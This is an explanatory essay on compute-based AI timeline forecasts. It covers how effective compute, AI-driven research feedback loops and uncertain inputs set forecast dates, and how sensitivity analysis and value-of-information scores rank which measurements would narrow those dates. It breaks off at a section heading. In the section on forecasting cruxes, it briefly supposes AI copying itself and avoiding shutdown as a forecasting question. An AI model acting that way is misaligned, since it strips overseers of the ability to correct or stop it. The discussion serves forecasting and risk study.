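# Which Measurements Would Most Narrow Compute-Based AI Timeline Forecasts

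## How compute-based forecasts turn measurements into dates

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the coding at an AI company or all desk work. Compute-based forecasts start from the computing power used to train an AI system ("compute"). Forecasters project how that power and the efficiency of the software will grow, then find the year in which the total reaches the amount they think is needed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in their RAND Corporation review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the central estimates from such models and from prediction markets place AI able to do most economically valuable work in the 2030s.

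A central estimate can hide a very wide range. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, each gave a range for when AI will take over coding at the leading AI company. Lifland gave a 10% chance that this happens before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it happens after October 2070. Better measurements could narrow such a range, by an amount that depends on where the measured number enters the calculation.

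### The basic calculation

Engineers measure the arithmetic needed to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP). Outside guesses put the largest training runs of early 2026 at around 10^27 FLOP. Better architectures, data and training methods keep reducing the arithmetic needed to reach the same ability. Software efficiency measures that saving against a reference date. If a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train a year ago now takes a fifth of that, software efficiency has risen fivefold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which gives the arithmetic a developer would have needed using the methods of the reference date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the same product using Anthropic's term for its algorithmic improvements, "compute multipliers".

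Because the two factors multiply, forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten, which they can simply add. They then pick a training requirement, the effective compute at which they think AI can do all the tasks in question, and divide:

$$\text{years to go} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{training requirement}) - \log_{10}(\text{effective compute today})}{\text{OOMs gained per year}}$$

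In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa uses growth rates of 2.6x a year for training compute and 5x a year for software efficiency. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.) Together these make 13x a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the requirement were 6 OOMs away, a millionfold, reaching it would take about 5.5 years (6 divided by 1.1), so a forecast starting in December 2026 would give a date of mid-2032.

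If that forecaster has the requirement wrong by one OOM, the date moves by about eleven months. An error in the growth rate moves the date more the further off the requirement is, and growth rates change. Kwa has compute growth slowing after 2029, eventually to 1.25x a year. If the whole slowdown arrived at once after three years, with software still improving 5x a year, the first three years would cover 3.3 OOMs. The other 2.7 would be covered at 0.8 a year, stretching the wait to 6.3 years.

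A company can count its own FLOP, but to say that software efficiency has risen fivefold, someone has to judge that an old model and a new one are equally capable, which requires a scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one scale. The AI Futures forecasters assume that every OOM of effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. In August 2026 they put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 a year, so if effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, one OOM would be worth 13 or 14 points. They concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the idea of one training-compute number fixing a model's capability "seems increasingly fraught".

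### When AI speeds up the research

The figure of 5.5 years assumes that effective compute keeps growing at the same pace. But software efficiency comes out of research, and AI now does part of that research. This makes a loop: with more effective compute AI can do more of the research tasks, so the laboratory gets more research done, so software efficiency rises faster, and effective compute with it. Kwa's model has the software half of the loop in one line:

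$$S' = R\,S^{1-\beta}$$

The proportional growth rate of software efficiency is S'/S = R / S^β, where S is software efficiency, S' is the speed at which it rises, and R is research output. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how much harder each further gain is to find. If β is 0.5, then after S has risen a hundredfold, the same research output produces a tenth of the yearly growth it did before. A laboratory that wants to keep S growing 5x a year therefore has to multiply its research output by 5^0.5, about 2.2, every year.

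Research output in turn depends on people and machines:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

L is human research labour, C is the compute researchers use to run experiments, and f is the automation fraction, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that people spend all their time on the tasks AI cannot do. Each of those tasks then gets 1/(1−f) times as much human labour as before, which is twice as much when AI can do half the tasks and ten times as much when it can do 90%. The exponents α and ζ are both below 1 in Kwa's ranges, so doubling either labour or compute less than doubles output.

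If α is 0.25 and ζ is 0.65, both within Kwa's ranges, and staff doubles every year, as Kwa assumes until 2029, then hiring and new chips raise research output by about 2.2x a year. That is just enough to keep software improving 5x a year if β is 0.5. Any contribution from AI would add to this. If the automation fraction jumped overnight from 50% to 90%, the remaining tasks would get five times the labour, research output would rise by half (5^0.25 is about 1.5), and effective compute would grow at about 1.5 OOMs a year instead of 1.1. The boost would then fade as faster software progress made further improvements harder to find, unless the automation fraction kept rising.

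Whether it climbs depends on the last piece of the model. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the automation slope v sets how steep the curve is. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to take AI from 50% of the tasks to 73%. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 99% takes 3.0 to 8.4 OOMs of growth in effective compute. The 6 OOMs in the worked example correspond to a 1/v of 3.

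With the loop in place, growth and automation depend on each other, so a single division no longer gives the date. Instead, a computer steps the equations forward in time until f or effective compute crosses the chosen threshold. Forecasters repeat this many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs from ranges they consider plausible. The forecast is the distribution of the resulting dates.

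### The models and the events they date

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) based the training requirement on how much computing it would take to train a human brain. Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent compute, added it to projected compute, and compared the total with that requirement. Most later models use this structure but differ in where they get the requirement and whether they include the loop.

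Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) keeps the brain-based requirement and adds a model of the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations for ordinary goods and services, hardware research, and software research, and AI can take over work in all three. Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. The difference in effective compute between those two points is called the FLOP gap.

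The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI turned into a forecasting model in 2023, bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws describe the regular decrease in a language model's prediction errors as its training grows. Epoch researchers used them to estimate how much training a model would need before a human judge required an entire scientific paper's worth of text, or far more, to tell its writing from an expert's. They treat this estimate as a soft upper bound, since there may be a way to reach the same ability with less training. The forecasting model extrapolates trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and has no feedback loop.

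Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), published two years later, is closer to Davidson's model. It converts effective compute into the share of all labour tasks that AI can do, converts that share into economic output, and lets the economy reinvest part of the output in more AI. Users choose the requirement for full automation, so the model is better for exploring scenarios than for producing one date. The limitations listed by the Epoch researchers include leaving out data and treating algorithmic progress as one-dimensional.

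The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The first version set the requirement by extrapolating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Since August 2026 the forecasters have combined this with two other anchors, the speed-up that AI gives to coding and the revenue of the leading AI company. Kwa published a simpler alternative in February 2026, with eight parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33.

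These models do not all date the same thing.

| Model | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | 2050 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive labour | 2045, with the 20% mark about 3.6 years earlier |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2029 |
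| *GATE*, 2025 | AI that can do all labour tasks | 2034 on its middle settings |
| AI Futures Model, as of August 2026 | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Kwa's model, 2026 | AI that does more than 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |

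The three AI Futures dates are the forecasters' own views, after each of them adjusted what the model gave.

An Automated Coder can write every experiment and still leave people to decide which ones are worth running. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between the two, the AI Futures forecasters place a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers dispensable. Kwa forecasts a different event. His curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so his model gives no date for full automation, whereas the AI Futures Model lets its coding curve run to 105% so that it crosses 100%.

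The choice of event can shift a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Two modellers whose dates are a few years apart may therefore differ only in which event they are forecasting.

### Which inputs are observed and which are guessed

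Spending and chip sales are the best-observed inputs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about 3x a year. Across the industry, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. These figures don't measure training compute alone, because the same chips also serve customers, but they make Kwa's 2.6x look reasonable for now. Updating such inputs can change a forecast a lot. Compute and algorithms both grew faster than Davidson expected, and updating his model for that brings its date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

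Forecasters infer how fast software efficiency improves. For the Direct Approach, Epoch AI took a measured rate of 0.4 OOMs a year in computer vision, with a range of roughly 0.24 to 0.78, and multiplied it by a guess about how well that rate carries over to other kinds of AI. Kwa's figure of 5x a year equals about 0.7 OOMs a year.

The rest is mostly judgment. Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". These include β, the automation slope, and the share of research that AI could already do in January 2026, which he put between 25% and 50%. The Epoch researchers polled themselves for several inputs to the Direct Approach, including the length of text a judge would need, which had an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

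A forecast based on a measured trend can still depend on a guess about the level the trend must reach. The AI Futures forecasters brought their dates forward in April 2026 partly because of new data on time horizons. But Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Only part of the shift in his median, from late 2029 to mid 2028, came from measurement.

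Until very recently, forecasters had to guess the strength of the feedback loop. In November 2026 METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers had unusual access to the company. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

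Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. If it stayed constant, that acceleration would cut the worked example's 5.5 years to 3.2. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an acceleration so soon at under 4%. They then kept only the existing simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

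## How to score what a measurement is worth

METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic moved forecasts sharply because the forecast dates depend heavily on that number and forecasters had been very unsure of it. A measurement must meet both conditions to be worth much. In the basic calculation, doubling the growth rate of effective compute halves the wait, but a forecaster who already knew that rate to within 2% would gain almost nothing from a better figure. Even an uncertain input isn't worth measuring if the best available measurement is far noisier than the current guess.

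### Changing one input at a time

Modellers usually rank inputs by varying them one at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. The modeller sets every input to its central value, moves one to its minimum and maximum, records how far the output shifts, then resets that input and repeats the process with the next. A tornado diagram shows these shifts as horizontal bars, with the longest on top.

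The length of a bar depends on the range of values the modeller tries. The basic calculation is T = G/g, where T is the wait in years, G is the gap in OOMs to the training requirement and g is the OOMs gained per year. With the earlier figures of G = 6 and g = 1.1, the wait is 5.5 years. Varying G by 25% either way gives waits from 4.1 to 6.8 years, and doing the same to g gives 4.4 to 7.3, so g looks slightly more important.

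But forecasters know g better than they know G. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals are 3.2 to 11.4 OOMs for G and 0.8 to 1.5 for g. Varying G over its interval gives waits of 2.9 to 10.4 years, while varying g gives waits of 4.0 to 7.5. The bar for G is now about twice as long as the bar for g, though the model is the same. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, object to charts that shift every input by the same percentage because this "rarely reflects realistic situations".

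Even with believable ranges, the method misses joint effects. Adding 2 OOMs to the gap adds 1.8 years to the wait if effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, and 2.5 years if it grows by 0.8. A tornado diagram shows only the 1.8-year figure, because it holds growth at its central value. Models with a feedback loop have more of these interactions. For instance, the automation slope matters more when β is low, because extra research output then produces more lasting growth.

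Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much is missed by varying inputs one at a time. If the possible values of ten inputs form a ten-dimensional cube, changing one input at a time from the center never leaves a sphere that fills a quarter of one percent of the cube. For a model with eight inputs, like Thomas Kwa's, the corresponding sphere fills 1.6%. The very early and very late dates tend to come from the corners of the cube, where several inputs are extreme at once.

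Modellers still use the method partly because its results are easy to interpret. If only one input changed, that input caused the change in the output. Saltelli and colleagues also suspect that some modellers would rather not see how uncertain their results really are.

### The share of variance an input carries

A forecaster deciding what to measure wants to know how much narrower the forecast would become, on average, if someone revealed the true value of an input X. The first-order index, also called the Sobol index, is that quantity as a fraction of the forecast's variance:

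$$S_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

To compute it, the forecaster fixes X at one value, runs the model many times with all the other inputs varying, and averages the resulting waits. Repeating this for many values of X, drawn from the range the forecaster believes, gives many averages. The variance of those averages, divided by the variance of all the waits together, is the index. It works as a measure of narrowing because total variance splits into two parts, as Da Veiga, Wahl and Gamboa (2008) set out in *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs*:

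$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)]$$

The last term is the variance that would remain, on average, once X was known. So the term before it is the variance that learning X removes.

In the example, ln G has a mean of ln 6 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5, and ln g has a mean of ln 1.1 and an SD of 0.25. These are the ranges given above, written in logarithms because forecasters' errors tend to be multiplicative. An SD of 0.5 gives the true gap about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 1.65 of 6 OOMs. Taking logs turns the division into a subtraction, ln T = ln G − ln g. If the forecaster's errors about G and g are independent, their variances of 0.25 and 0.0625 add to 0.3125, so G accounts for 80% of the variance in ln T and g for 20%. The 80% interval for the wait is 2.7 to 11.2 years from December 2026, or August 2029 to early 2038.

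An input with twice the SD of another has four times its share of the variance, because variance is the square of the SD. A tornado diagram would understate this difference.

Measured in years instead of logs, the split is 77% for G, 18% for g, and 5% for their interaction, which disappears only when the forecaster learns both. Analysts also compute a total-order index, which is an input's own share (its first-order index) plus every interaction it takes part in. Here it would be 82% for G and 23% for g. In a model with a strong feedback loop, the two indices could differ far more, and an input with a small first-order index might become worth measuring once something else was known.

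Variance is a poor measure for some forecasts. Lifland's range for AI taking over coding stretches past 2070, and a few simulated futures with dates in the 2200s could dominate the variance. A forecast that allows for the event never happening has no finite variance. Working in logs or comparing the widths of 80% intervals helps with the long tail. For outputs with heavy tails, Kozlova and Yeomans describe measures that track how far the whole distribution shifts when one input is fixed, though the resulting numbers are harder to interpret. They also describe Monte Carlo filtering, which is useful when all that matters is whether the event comes before a deadline such as 2030. The analyst sorts the simulated futures into those that meet the deadline and those that miss it, then looks for inputs whose values differ between the two groups.

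The index is also no more reliable than the ranges that go into it. If the forecaster had given ln G an SD of 0.25, G and g would each have accounted for half the variance. Many of those ranges are guesses, and people who are too sure of a guess will underestimate the value of checking it. Saltelli and colleagues recommend that auditors check whether a modeller has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs.

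### Measurements with errors

No instrument will give the exact value of G. The expected value of sample information extends the index to imperfect measurements. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, give it this form when the aim is to estimate a single quantity:

$$\mathrm{EVSI}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(T) - E_y[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid y)]$$

Here y is the data a study would produce. The expected narrowing of the forecast is the current variance minus the variance the forecaster expects to remain, averaged over the study's possible results. Dividing by Var(T) puts it on the same scale as the first-order index.

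When the uncertainties are normal on the log scale, as in the example, the share removed has a simple form:

$$\text{share of variance removed} = S_X \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + e^2}$$

σ is the SD of the forecaster's present uncertainty about X, and e is the SD of the measurement's error. A perfect measurement has e = 0 and removes the whole of S_X. A measurement exactly as uncertain as the forecaster's own guess removes half of it.

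| What the forecaster learns | Share of variance removed | 80% interval for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0% | 2.7 to 11.2 years |
| g, with error SD 0.25 | 10% | 2.8 to 10.8 years |
| g exactly | 20% | 2.9 to 10.4 years |
| G, with error SD 0.5 | 40% | 3.1 to 9.5 years |
| G, with error SD 0.5, and g exactly | 60% | 3.5 to 8.6 years |
| G exactly | 80% | 4.0 to 7.5 years |

Even a crude measurement of the gap G is worth more than exact knowledge of the growth rate g, unless the error on G has an SD of 0.87 or more. At an SD of 0.87, the study would be off by more than a factor of 2.4 about a third of the time.

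A forecast interval narrows by a smaller percentage than the variance does. Removing 40% of the variance cuts the SD by only 23%, so the interval still spans more than six years after the noisy measurement of G.

The intervals in the table also assume that the measurement matches the forecaster's central estimate. If the study of G finds 12 OOMs instead of 6, a forecaster who trusts the study and the earlier guess equally moves to 8.5 OOMs, and the interval becomes 4.4 to 13.4 years. The late end is about three times the early end, the same ratio as if the study had found 6, but the interval spans nine years, which is more than it did before the measurement.

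Averaging studies only partly reduces error. A second, independent study of G with the same error would raise the share removed from 40% to 53%. If both studies used the same flawed benchmark, the second would add much less, or even nothing. The error also has to include any mismatch between what was measured and the input the model needs. For example, a laboratory might know to the minute how long its test tasks take a skilled human and still know little about what share of real research work AI can do.

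The value of a study also depends on what the forecaster already believes. Jackson and colleagues examined an estimate of how many men who have sex with men in London had undiagnosed HIV. One source was an anonymous survey of men attending sexual health clinics, with 85 usable results so far. Under strong assumptions about men who had not been tested, surveying up to 1,000 more would not have noticeably narrowed the estimate. Without those assumptions, surveying 500 more would have cut the variance by about 55%, and even an unlimited survey could have cut it by only 70%. Most of the uncertainty about diagnosed infections came from parameters on which direct data would be hard to get.

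Their method estimates the value of a study from simulation runs that a forecaster already has. Each run contains a value of X and a date. The forecaster adds simulated error to the values of X, fits a smooth curve that predicts the date from the noisy values, and divides the variance of the predictions by the variance of the dates. The result is the share of the variance in dates that a study with that error would remove, and the forecaster can calculate it without running the study.

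A study that bears on only one input can't be worth more than knowing that input exactly, but a study that bears on several inputs can be worth more than exact knowledge of any one of them. For example, the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic depends on how many tasks AI can do, how well extra labour turns into research output, and how quickly improvements get harder to find. The estimate therefore constrains all three, though it can't separate them.

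### When the inputs are linked

The example so far assumes that learning g would not change the forecaster's estimate of G, but often it would. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, each OOM corresponds to 13.6 points, and a requirement 82 points above today's frontier is 6 OOMs away. Suppose a better study finds that effective compute grows by 1.5 OOMs a year. Each OOM then corresponds to only 10 points, and the requirement is 8.2 OOMs away. The wait is 5.5 years in both cases, because it is 82 points divided by 15 points a year. If the requirement is a level on a capability scale, and the forecaster trusts the trend on that scale, a better figure for effective compute growth doesn't change the forecast wait.

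The link can also run the other way, because someone who thinks that AI progress is generally faster than people admit may believe both that growth is high and that little of the gap remains. Evidence for one belief would then strengthen the other. The table shows how the example changes when the correlation between ln G and ln g is 0.5 or −0.5.

| Correlation | 80% interval for the wait | Removed by learning G exactly | Removed by learning g exactly |
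|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 to 12.7 years | 89% | 57% |
| 0 | 2.7 to 11.2 years | 80% | 20% |
| +0.5 | 3.1 to 9.5 years | 75% | 0% |

In the bottom row, faster growth than expected shortens the wait directly but also implies a larger gap, and the two effects cancel on average. In the top row, learning g is worth nearly three times as much as without the link, because it is also evidence about G. The two shares in that row add to 146%. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes this as a general problem with dependent inputs, whose first-order effects can sum to more than the total variance. Da Veiga and colleagues explain that this happens because the calculation counts the same information several times.

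Statisticians differ on how to handle this. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, argue that ordinary indices no longer directly show which uncertainty to reduce. They recommend Shapley effects, a rule from game theory that divides the overlap fairly so that the shares sum to 100%. In the top row of the table, this would give G 66% and g 34%. Da Veiga and colleagues hold that the first-order index still identifies the input that would reduce the variance most if fixed.

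For choosing a single measurement, Da Veiga and colleagues seem right, because the first-order index is by definition the average reduction in variance from learning one input. In the bottom row, the Shapley rule gives g a share of 12.5%, although learning g alone would remove none of the variance. g gets this share because learning it would remove the last 25% of the variance for someone who already knew G. So the order of measurements can matter, and two linked inputs may be worth measuring together or hardly worth measuring at all.

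### One forecaster or two

Everything above concerns one forecaster's uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree, and a measurement that narrows both their forecasts may leave the two just as far apart.

Suppose two forecasters agree on growth of 1.1 OOMs a year, but one puts the gap at 3 OOMs and the other at 12. Their central estimates of the wait are 2.7 and 10.9 years. If they learn that growth is exactly 0.8 OOMs a year, each forecast gets narrower, but the central estimates become 3.8 and 15 years, so the disagreement grows from about eight years to eleven. If they instead get a measurement of the gap, and each trusts it as much as their own guess, each moves halfway towards it on the log scale. The ratio between their estimates of the gap then falls from 4 to 2, whatever the measurement is.

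That second result depends on both forecasters being uncertain enough to change their estimates substantially. If the one who says 3 is nearly certain (an SD of 0.1) and the other is not (0.5), a measurement of 24 OOMs with an error of 0.5 moves their estimates to about 3.3 and 17, further apart than they started.

The Forecasting Research Institute has turned this distinction into two measures for yes-or-no questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used both in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

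Value of information scores a crux for one person. It compares the person's probability for the ultimate question, U, with what it would become after each answer to the crux, c, and weights the two changes by how likely each answer is:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U|\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Dividing the result by the most a person could learn, which is what they would learn from the answer to U itself, gives the fraction of uncertainty that the crux would remove. This fraction is similar to the first-order index, but it applies to uncertainty about an event instead of variance in a date.

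The fractions tend to be small. In one worked example in the study, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. The question removes only about 2% of her uncertainty, although those changes look substantial. For at least half the participants in each group, the best crux in the set was worth 5% to 10%.

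Dramatic but improbable events score badly for a related reason. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that an event that would cause a huge update has little value if the forecaster thinks it is extremely unlikely. The score for a study that might overturn everyone's timeline should therefore account for how likely it is to do so. The experts they interviewed still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over more likely, less dramatic ones. Popularity is also a poor guide. When eight skilled forecasters rated questions due to be settled by 2030, those drawn from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

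The value of discrimination of a crux for two people is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once the crux is settled. A crux with a positive score is convergent, and one with a negative score is divergent, meaning that settling it should push them further apart. A convergent crux is good when the two people disagree about what will happen but agree about how it should change their forecasts. For example, suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% after an AI-driven economic boom and almost zero without one. Finding out whether the boom happens would settle nearly all of their disagreement.

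Convergent cruxes are questions whose answers are expected to narrow a pair's disagreement. Among real pairs of worried and sceptical participants, one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5% of the disagreement. Different evidence would also inform the two groups. Learning whether economic growth would become transformative by 2070 would remove about 9% of the median worried participant's uncertainty and 0.02% of the median sceptic's.

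Evidence from this decade can settle a forecast about coding in 2029 more easily than one about catastrophe in 2100, so the small percentages need not carry over to timelines. The difference between narrowing and convergence still applies, because a more accurate measurement of the time horizon will not bring agreement among people who disagree about how much a given time horizon implies.

### Four questions to ask of each candidate

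1. How far does the date move over the range that people now believe? This range should come from the forecasters' stated uncertainty or from the spread between them, since the answer for an arbitrary 25% change can rank the inputs wrongly.
2. How precisely can anyone measure the quantity today? The error needs to be on the same scale as the uncertainty it would reduce, and has to include the mismatch between what a study observes and what the model needs.
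3. How long does a better measurement take? Its value falls as the forecast event approaches, and a study that reports after the event is worth nothing to the forecast.
4. Who holds the data? Chip sales leave traces that outsiders can follow. How much faster a laboratory's own research is going is something the laboratory knows best, and it can keep the evidence private, as Anthropic largely did with METR's assessment.

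## What published sensitivity analyses show

Several modellers have published partial answers to the first of those questions, how far a date moves over the range of values that people believe. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, varied the inputs to the Full Takeoff Model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes some tests of its own treatment of time horizons. Kwa, at METR, tested both that model and the simpler alternative to it. An early 2025 update of Davidson's model changed its inputs in two separate steps.

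| Model | Event | Input changed | Range tried | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | Training requirement, with a FLOP gap to match | 10^33 FLOP and 3 OOMs, to 10^39 FLOP and 6 OOMs | 2038 to 2050 |
| Davidson's, 2023 | Same | Median of the range for the training requirement | 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP | 2043 to 2033 |
| Davidson's, 2023 | Same | Speed of software progress | Doubling every 2.5 years, to something faster | 2 to 5 years earlier |
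| Davidson's, 2023 | Same | Longer thinking time as a substitute for training | Ruled out, to allowed | About 5 years earlier |
| Davidson's, updated 2025 | AI that could do all economic tasks | Growth of effective compute | 2.5x to 12x a year | 2040 to late 2034 |
| Davidson's, updated 2025 | Same | Share of AI research that AI can already do | New estimate, cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP | 2040 to 2032 |
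| Davidson's, updated 2025 | Same | Both of these | As above | 2040 to late 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Doubling difficulty growth factor | Well below 1, to 1 | 2028 to 2049 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | Same | Doubling difficulty growth factor | Kokotajlo's value, to 1 | 2029 to 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings, factor at 1 | Same | Present doubling time | Kokotajlo's value, to 4 months | 2034 to 2030 |
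| Kwa's, 2026 | AI that does over 99% of AI research and development | Diminishing returns (β) | Full range, to 0.9 | 2032 to 2034 |
| Kwa's, 2026 | Same | Inverse of the automation slope (1/v) | Full range, to 3.6 | 2032 to 2036 |
| Kwa's, 2026 | Same | Labour's share in producing research | 0.12 to 0.35 | Little change |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the events differ and some modellers tried much wider ranges than others.

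Epoch AI's two models add little here. The Direct Approach's output changes with its inputs much as the result of a simple division would, and GATE's date depends mostly on the requirement its user chooses.

### Davidson's model

Davidson moved each input from a "conservative" value to an "aggressive" one while holding the others fixed, then ranked the inputs by their effect. The training requirement had the largest effect, followed by the FLOP gap. The next two were the penalty for doing research in parallel (how much faster research goes if the effort doubles) and the returns to software research. The last three were two inputs about how AI would automate research and one about substituting thinking time for training.

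This ranking is for takeoff speed, measured as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. It doesn't apply to arrival dates, because a wider FLOP gap makes takeoff longer but full automation sooner. Suppose doing every task still takes 10^36 FLOP, but the gap widens from 4 OOMs to 6. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs only 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

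Oddly, AI can also reach the 6% mark earlier in the model when the requirement for full automation rises and the 20% point stays fixed. This is probably because the model places its early milestones by stretching one curve, so raising the requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest. The shift matters because Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" and start spending heavily on AI at the 6% mark.

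Davidson compared arrival dates in three cases. A requirement of 10^33 FLOP gives 2038, 10^36 gives 2044 and 10^39 gives 2050, or about two years per OOM. Cotra's earlier model, which has no feedback loop, gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same requirements, or about three years per OOM. The loop makes the date less sensitive to the requirement because AI that falls short of the full requirement already speeds up progress toward it. Davidson puts the effect of that help at about 6 years and the effect of faster growth in spending at about 2. The three cases don't isolate the effect of the requirement, because the gap also grows from 3 OOMs to 6.

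Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, drawing every input at random from its range. *Monte Carlo analysis*, on the model's website, gives a median of 2043 for the automation of all cognitive tasks, with a 20% chance by 2032 and an 80% chance by 2070. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement by five OOMs, to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved ten years earlier. The span from the 20% date to the 80% date shrank from 38 years to about 16, mostly because the dates were nearer.

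### Two updates to one model

The 2025 update is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on a published model. Its starting forecast was 2040, somewhat earlier than in Davidson's own tables, perhaps because it allowed AI to make up for less training with more thinking time. Replacing Davidson's growth rates with newer data on compute and algorithms raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5x a year to about 12x and moved the forecast to late 2034. With the original growth rates, replacing the requirement based on the human brain with one inferred from how much AI research late-2024 AI could do gave 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028.

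Faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower, so the two effects overlap. Measured from early 2025, the wait fell from 15 years to about 10 with the new growth rates alone, to 7 with the new requirement alone, and to just under 4 with both. Adding the separate shifts of about 5 and 8 years would have put the date in late 2026. If the proportional reductions had multiplied, as they do in the basic calculation, the wait would have been about 4.6 years. The size of each effect therefore depends on the order of the changes, with the new growth rates shortening the wait by five years under the old requirement but by a little over three under the new one.

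Compute growing 12x a year adds 2.7 times as many orders of magnitude annually as compute growing 2.5x, which would have cut a 15-year wait to under 6 years if the faster growth had lasted. The update moved the forecast only to late 2034, partly because it used cautious assumptions. Davidson's model also limits the share of the world's chip supply that a single training run can use, so compute can't keep growing that fast indefinitely.

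The second change had a large effect because it replaced the brain with current AI as the anchor. With that anchor, the exact share of research tasks that AI is estimated to be able to do matters much less. Under the gap that Davidson assumed, a share of 1% implies a requirement of about 5×10^32 FLOP and a share of 2.5% implies 2×10^32, a difference of less than half an order of magnitude.

### The AI Futures Model

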